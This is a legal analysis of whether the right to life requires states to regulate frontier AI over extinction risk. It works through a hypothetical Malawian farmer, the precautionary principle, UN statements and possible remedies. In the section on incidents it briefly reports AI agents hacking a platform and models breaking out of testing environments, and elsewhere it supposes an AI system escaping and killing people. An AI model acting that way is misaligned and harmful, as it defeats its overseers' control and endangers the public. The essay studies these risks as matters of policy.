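The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Such a rule is needed because waiting for evidence can be fatal. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN said of small island states waiting for conclusive evidence of climate change, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The same reasoning fits AI well, because if AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to improve the law.

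It is much less clear whether the principle is part of general international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards treating it as customary law. Five years earlier, a World Trade Organization panel had found no authoritative international ruling that recognised it as such. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also rely on it, and that the European Union's courts apply it to public health. But the principle has spread mostly because states agreed to it for one subject after another, and they have not yet done so for AI and extinction. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 requires its members to consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but it does not address extinction.

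Lawyers also disagree about what the principle demands. On a strict reading, a company may not release a dangerous product until it has shown that the product is safe. Druzin and colleagues think this would be logical for AI because developers have most of the relevant information, but they accept that the strict reading lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. On a weak reading, the principle only permits governments to act. It would protect the United States from a trade-law complaint if the government stopped the release, but would not require the government to stop it.

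The argument requires a reading between these two, in which governments must take some reasonable steps against a danger they cannot yet measure. The 2011 ruling supports this reading, because it made precaution part of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and held that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". This reading also makes the argument rely less on its fourth step. Hardly anyone denies that states owe due diligence towards threats to life, and a government that ignored every plausible warning would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care, whatever the status of the precautionary principle.

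Critics say that the precautionary principle exaggerates dangers and neglects benefits. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle who nonetheless accepts "a large margin of safety" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

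This answers the charge that precaution is always irrational, but it doesn't establish how much safety to require. The Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective" favors the cheapest way of reaching a government's goal but doesn't set the goal. If delaying the release would let children die whom the system could have saved, a cautious government risks irreversible harm whether it delays or allows the release. The principle therefore gives much stronger support to a year of testing that removes most of the danger than to a permanent ban.

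### A danger that experts dispute

A government must protect people only from threats it can foresee. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), where a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy's father dead, the European Court asked whether the police knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to particular people. The Californian release would probably fail that test. In an even less encouraging decision from 1997, Swiss people living near a nuclear power station lost a complaint about how their government had extended the station's operating licence, because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific and imminent danger.

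Druzin and colleagues prefer the standard in the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, which covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and under which a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. They also rely on European cases about dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir close to people's homes. Those cases, however, involved familiar dangers, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that kill everyone. Engineers knew from long experience that methane can explode, and experts warned the authorities of that risk at the rubbish tip in Istanbul two years before an explosion there killed 39 people.

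*Billy v. Australia* is weaker support than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite the case, a complaint by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, because the Human Rights Committee was willing to consider threats 10 to 15 years away. But in 2022 the Committee rejected the islanders' claim under the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. It upheld only their claims about their homes and culture. The Committee's reasoning about time might help the farmer, though. The sea rises slowly enough for a government to build walls as it learns more, but nobody could take protective measures after an AI system had escaped and begun killing people. The only time to judge whether a government had done enough would therefore be before the release.

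A danger can be foreseeable even when experts disagree about it. If two of the five engineers who inspect a bridge think it may collapse, the council cannot say after a collapse that the danger was unforeseeable. It might reasonably say that two engineers' opinions did not justify demolishing the bridge, but it would need a good explanation for not even limiting the weight of lorries. Disagreement about AI is likewise more relevant to how much a government must do than to whether it must do anything.

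### Control, cause and reasonable care

Even if the right to life requires the United States to regulate AI, the farmer benefits only indirectly unless the duty is owed to her. Under the causal model, it is owed to her if the United States controls the source of a foreseeable harm to her rights. Druzin and colleagues think this rule clearly covers AI, and cite the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion. But they discuss this only briefly, and AI differs from climate change in ways that affect how each part of the rule applies.

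| Part of the test | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the source | Every state controls a small share of emissions | A few states can license or stop the developers |
| Causal link | Scientists have measured the harm, but each state's share is hard to isolate | One release could cause the whole harm, but no catastrophe has happened |
| Foreseeability | Governments have accepted the main findings for decades | Experts disagree widely about the danger |
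| Reasonable steps | States have agreed on targets against which courts can judge them | States have agreed on no standard |

The farmer's case is strongest on control. The Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted Argentina's ability to regulate its emissions as enough control, and the United States can regulate a company in California at least as easily. But it has to act before the company publishes the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone with enough computers could then run a copy and the government would lose most of its control. Taiwan's position is less clear. It could restrict exports of the chips, but it does not decide what American companies build with them, so any duty it has is probably narrower.

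After an AI disaster, causation would be easier to show than in a climate case, because a judge would not have to divide the blame among nearly 200 countries and could perhaps trace the deaths to one system. Before a disaster, the farmer can only point to what might happen. That may not satisfy the Committee, since the children who brought the earlier claim had already been ill. The German court in Lliuya's case against RWE was willing to act before any damage occurred, but the danger Lliuya could show was too small.

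General Comment 36 requires the effect on life to be "direct" as well as foreseeable. If an AI system escaped and attacked people, the effect would probably be direct. If a terrorist designed a virus with the system's help, it might not be, because other people's choices would come between the AI system's release and the deaths. The link between the state's duties and the harm is stronger here than it was for the Canadian firms that built homes on Palestinian villagers' land, because the AI company is acting inside the United States and those firms were acting outside Canada.

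The US government could also argue that a rival abroad would soon release a similar system. A comparable defence by Switzerland failed in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and the US defence would probably be weaker, because so many leading developers are American that regulating them would have a real prospect of reducing the danger.

The last part of the test concerns what the government did. Due diligence does not require success. A government would probably have done its duty, even if the system later killed people, if it had required independent tests, checked the results and kept the power to stop the release. Courts also leave governments a wide choice of methods. If American regulators had studied the engineers' estimate and decided that a one in ten thousand chance was worth taking, many judges would hesitate to replace that judgment with their own.

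The farmer's lawyers would do better to argue that the law required no regulator to make such a judgment. Switzerland lost *KlimaSeniorinnen* largely because it had never set a proper limit on its total emissions, and the court did not have to decide what that limit should be. A California law passed in 2025 makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but as of early December 2026 the bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model had not been enacted. A court that accepted the causal model could find this gap unlawful without deciding how much risk is too much.

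### Warnings and incidents as evidence

Some of the best evidence that the danger is foreseeable comes from the industry. In 2023 leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it may kill everyone before the end of the decade.

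AI companies' warnings about their own products make it difficult for the companies, and for a government that has heard them, to say that no one had thought of the risk. Courts usually give some weight to statements that count against the speaker, such as a drug company's chief executive saying in public that a pill may be deadly. The AI companies' warnings are less clearly against their interests, because a claim that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large companies.

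Governments have made similar statements. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. A lawyer for the farmer could cite the declaration to show that a government knew of the danger, as the Committee on the Rights of the Child did with Argentina's signature of the UN climate convention. The declaration is weaker evidence, because the climate convention was based on a large body of measurements.

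A court needs grounds for fearing a disaster, not only warnings of one, and the incidents of 2026 provide some. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. A spokeswoman for the UN human rights office considered this a sign that frontier AI is advancing faster than its safeguards, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also said that their models broke out of testing environments.

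These incidents are roughly comparable to near misses in aviation, which investigators examine without waiting for a collision. The incidents show that AI systems sometimes get past restrictions and that skilled developers fail to prevent it, but not that any present system could kill everybody or would try to if it could. They also don't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

The incidents are much better evidence for the risk of smaller disasters than for the risk of extinction. If agents can break into one platform, it is foreseeable that others may break into a hospital's computers or a power grid, and people could die. The right to life applies however few people are at risk, so this danger is enough to trigger some duty to regulate. Measures such as secure testing, monitoring of agents and prompt incident reports would help against both dangers. The farmer's lawyers might therefore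 avoid much of the dispute about extinction by basing their case on lesser harms that have become easier to predict. They would then have to show that those harms could reach Malawi, perhaps through an attack on a hospital network or a mobile payment system there.

### What the UN human rights office has asked for

On 18 June 2026 the office of Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, published a report on what human rights law requires of states at every stage of an AI system's life. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report recommends that governments continuously assess AI's effects on human rights, give oversight bodies enough money and power, and cooperate on risks that cross borders. It also recommends that they apply the precautionary principle and refrain from or prohibit the use of AI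 in high-risk settings if they cannot reduce the risks effectively.

This gives some support to Druzin and colleagues' case for extending precaution beyond the environment. But the report's examples are law enforcement, border management, welfare and military uses, where governments mostly use AI on people under their authority. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* lists the same kinds of use as the report's main concern. A company that releases a general-purpose system worldwide presents a different problem, and a further argument is needed to get from a ban on unreliable police software to a limit on the risk of extinction.

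Türk (2026) went further in *HRC 63*, a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September. He said he shared industry insiders' concerns about an existential risk to humanity, and asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. Including supply chains brings in places such as Taiwan, which a rule aimed only at the developers' home states would miss.

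The demand for guarantees goes beyond the law as Druzin and colleagues describe it, because due diligence requires reasonable care and cannot require certainty. Türk also did not explain how the catastrophe might happen. His spokeswoman mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be very serious but far short of extinction.

In a more specific open letter a week later, Türk asked the states that host frontier companies to verify what the companies' systems can do and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. He welcomed Dario Amodei's proposal that the industry slow down to build safeguards, but he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted China and the United States to align their rules so that companies could not gain from the weaker ones. He wrote that no company should decide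 alone "which risks the world must accept". Global Issues also reports his view that the few states that host these companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly.

The speech, the letter and the June report are not legally binding. A High Commissioner can investigate, advise and criticise, but cannot make law or give orders to a government. The phrase "particular obligation" therefore creates no new duty, although Türk may be describing one that states already have. He also has little influence with the US government, which opposed giving him a new term.

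The letter could still have a legal effect, even without Türk having any special power. AFP's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) reported that it went to governments as well as AI developers and warned them of "irreversible change", so a court could later use it as evidence of what a government knew in September 2026. Similarly, a tenant's letter about a smell of gas does not oblige the landlord to obey the tenant, but it makes it much harder for the landlord to claim after an explosion that nobody had warned him.

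### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do address companies directly. They set out a responsibility for all companies to respect human rights in their own operations and business relationships. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) explains that this includes due diligence when companies design or deploy digital technology. A company should find out how its work might harm people, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and tell the public about those measures.

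Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every possible harm at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone could put it right. Human extinction would be the worst possible harm on all three measures, so a company following the Principles could not leave it out of its assessment simply because it is unlikely. The Principles also call for companies to consult people they may harm, or credible representatives if direct consultation is impractical. The Californian company cannot speak to eight billion people, but it apparently has not considered consulting even organisations of farmers in southern Africa before the release, which it could do.

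None of this is a legal obligation. Human rights treaties bind the states that join them, and companies cannot join. When the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, it approved a standard of good conduct, not a treaty. A company that ignores them may lose customers or investors, but no international court can fine it. States began negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights in 2014 and were still negotiating in November 2025.

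National law can turn parts of the standard into binding duties. Courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia have recently found that companies can be accountable for human rights abuses connected with their business, according to UN News (2025). In his letter, Türk asks governments for a similar measure, mandatory due diligence. However, much of the existing guidance is for companies other than AI developers. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) devoted a report to states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it, so the report has more advice for a bank in Malawi that uses an American system to assess loans than for the system's developer.

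### The American position and why it matters

The United States still relies on a literal reading of the Covenant that excludes everyone outside its territory. This reading has weak legal support, but the government can maintain it because no court has the power to overrule the government on this question, and the Human Rights Committee can only disagree.

For most dangers, if one country refused to accept duties abroad, the wider rule would still bind many others. Frontier AI is different because developers in the United States make more of the leading models than developers in any other country, and those in China make most of the rest. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the Covenant's duties do not bind it. Although the Covenant is the treaty that best supports the argument of Druzin and colleagues, it therefore helps a Malawian least against the two governments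 that could do most to protect her.

They partly answer this by arguing that the right to life also belongs to customary law and so binds states whatever treaties they have joined. But a state can accept a customary right to life while denying that it owes that right to people abroad. Customary law depends on what states do and what they accept as binding, so steady objections from a state as powerful as the United States make it harder to show that all states accept a duty to people abroad.

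Even on the American reading, the United States has duties to its own residents. A Californian is in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, so the Covenant protects her right to life on any reading. If that right obliges the United States to require licences for dangerous AI systems, the farmer will be safer too. The farmer's lawyers might therefore achieve more by helping a Californian to bring a case than by bringing one in the farmer's name, though she would then depend on somebody else's complaint.

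### Whether talk of catastrophe neglects present harms

Some people who work on human rights and ethics want less discussion of extinction. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, compare the warnings to an old Buddhist story in which a hare is hit on the head by a fruit, announces that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They argue that existential risk attracts headlines and draws attention from the harm AI is doing now. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has made the same complaint, as did Domino and Weedon in September 2026.

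One of their reasons is that the people who warn of catastrophe often have a stake in AI. AI companies profit from the technology, so it is risky to let them decide which of its dangers deserve attention. Another is that these people come mostly from rich Western countries. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, none of which represented Africa or South America. They also cite research suggesting that AI is especially likely to discriminate when developers in rich countries build it and people elsewhere live with the results. Suppose the farmer asks for a loan to buy seed, and the bank's software, trained on data from American customers, rejects her because she is paid in cash. She could lose a harvest this year, while the catastrophe will probably never happen.

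This is a fair complaint about how newspapers and conferences spend their time, but it is less persuasive as an objection to the farmer's legal claim, because the rights at stake are often the same. Software that wrongly denies a patient treatment can threaten her life, and so can an engineered virus. In both cases the government may have failed in the same duty to protect people from what companies do. Türk's letter mentions threats to life, food, privacy, health and security together. Many of the measures it proposes, such as incident reports and human rights due diligence, would help with both kinds of harm.

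Jecker and colleagues also worry that people will sacrifice the living for an enormous number of future people. That is a reasonable worry about some versions of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. But the argument from the right to life rests only on people now alive, including the farmer and those whom AI already harms. Jecker and colleagues conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent problems. Some human rights campaigners have gone further. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

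The two concerns can still compete. If a regulator has money for 50 inspectors and sends them all to watch the training of new models, nobody will check the loan software. A law that allows only a few licensed companies to build powerful systems might reduce the chance of catastrophe but give those companies more control over what happens to everyone else. Governments can avoid some of this by paying for both kinds of work separately. Both are needed because a safe frontier model may still treat the farmer unfairly.

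### What the farmer could do today

Suppose the farmer learns of the engineers' estimate a month before the release and finds a lawyer who will work for free. Her easiest complaint would be against her own government. Individuals can bring complaints against Malawi to the Human Rights Committee and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, usually after trying its own courts. But Malawi cannot stop the release, so winning would not remove the danger. She would also most likely lose, because Malawi would probably have met its duty if it had protested to Washington and made reasonable preparations for an emergency.

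She could not bring the same complaint against the United States, which has never accepted the Human Rights Committee's procedure for individual complaints. Her daughter could not complain either, because the United States has not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A group could raise the issue when the Committee next reviews how the United States applies the Covenant. The Committee might then recommend AI legislation, but the US government would be free to ignore the recommendation.

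The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights is more promising. It can consider petitions against the United States under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which protects the right to life. It has accepted that the United States can have duties to people abroad, including foreigners at Guantánamo Bay. An American organisation could file a petition on the farmer's behalf. The Commission can also ask a state to take urgent measures to prevent irreparable harm, which might suit a release only a month away.

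In 2005 a group of Inuit people brought a similar petition, asking the Commission to find that American greenhouse gas emissions violated their rights. The Commission declined to process it because, it said, the petition did not contain enough information to show a violation. The farmer's evidence of harm would be weaker than that of the Inuit, who could point to melting ice, because she could point only to a probability. The Inter-American Court's later opinions would help her on jurisdiction, but the Commission might still reject her petition for lack of harm. Even if she won, the Commission could only make recommendations, which the United States does not regard as binding.

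American courts could stop the company, but they would probably refuse to hear her case. Federal courts generally require a person to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a one in ten thousand chance of death would probably not count. She could not rely on the Covenant either, because the Senate approved it on the understanding that people could not enforce its main provisions directly in American courts. In a California state court, she might argue that the release is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety of the community. But a private person can bring such a claim only if the nuisance harms her differently from the rest of the public, and the farmer faces the same danger as everyone else. The rule is meant to prevent thousands of people from suing over one blocked road, but here it would prevent anyone, except perhaps a public prosecutor,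 from suing over a threat to the whole world.

She could also use two other procedures at very little expense. She could write to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which can send a letter to the company and the US government and publish it with their replies. Or she could complain to the US office set up under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which can offer mediation, though the company may refuse. Either complaint might embarrass the company or give journalists a reason to ask about the engineers' estimate, but neither could force the company to delay the release.

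Her government has a few options that she lacks. The United States has accepted a procedure that lets other states complain about it to the Human Rights Committee, but only if they have accepted the procedure too. South Africa and Ghana have done so, and Malawi would have to do so first. If Malawi then complained, the Committee would try to arrange a friendly settlement but could not impose one. Malawi also could not simply sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general consent to such cases in the 1980s.

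Malawi could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on what states owe one another, and people abroad, when they allow dangerous AI systems. A request needs only a majority, and no state has a veto. An opinion would not bind the United States, but it could settle some of the disputes about precaution and duties abroad, and judges elsewhere would take it seriously. Malawi would need to start soon, because Pacific students began the campaign for the climate opinion in 2019 and the International Court of Justice did not deliver it until July 2025.
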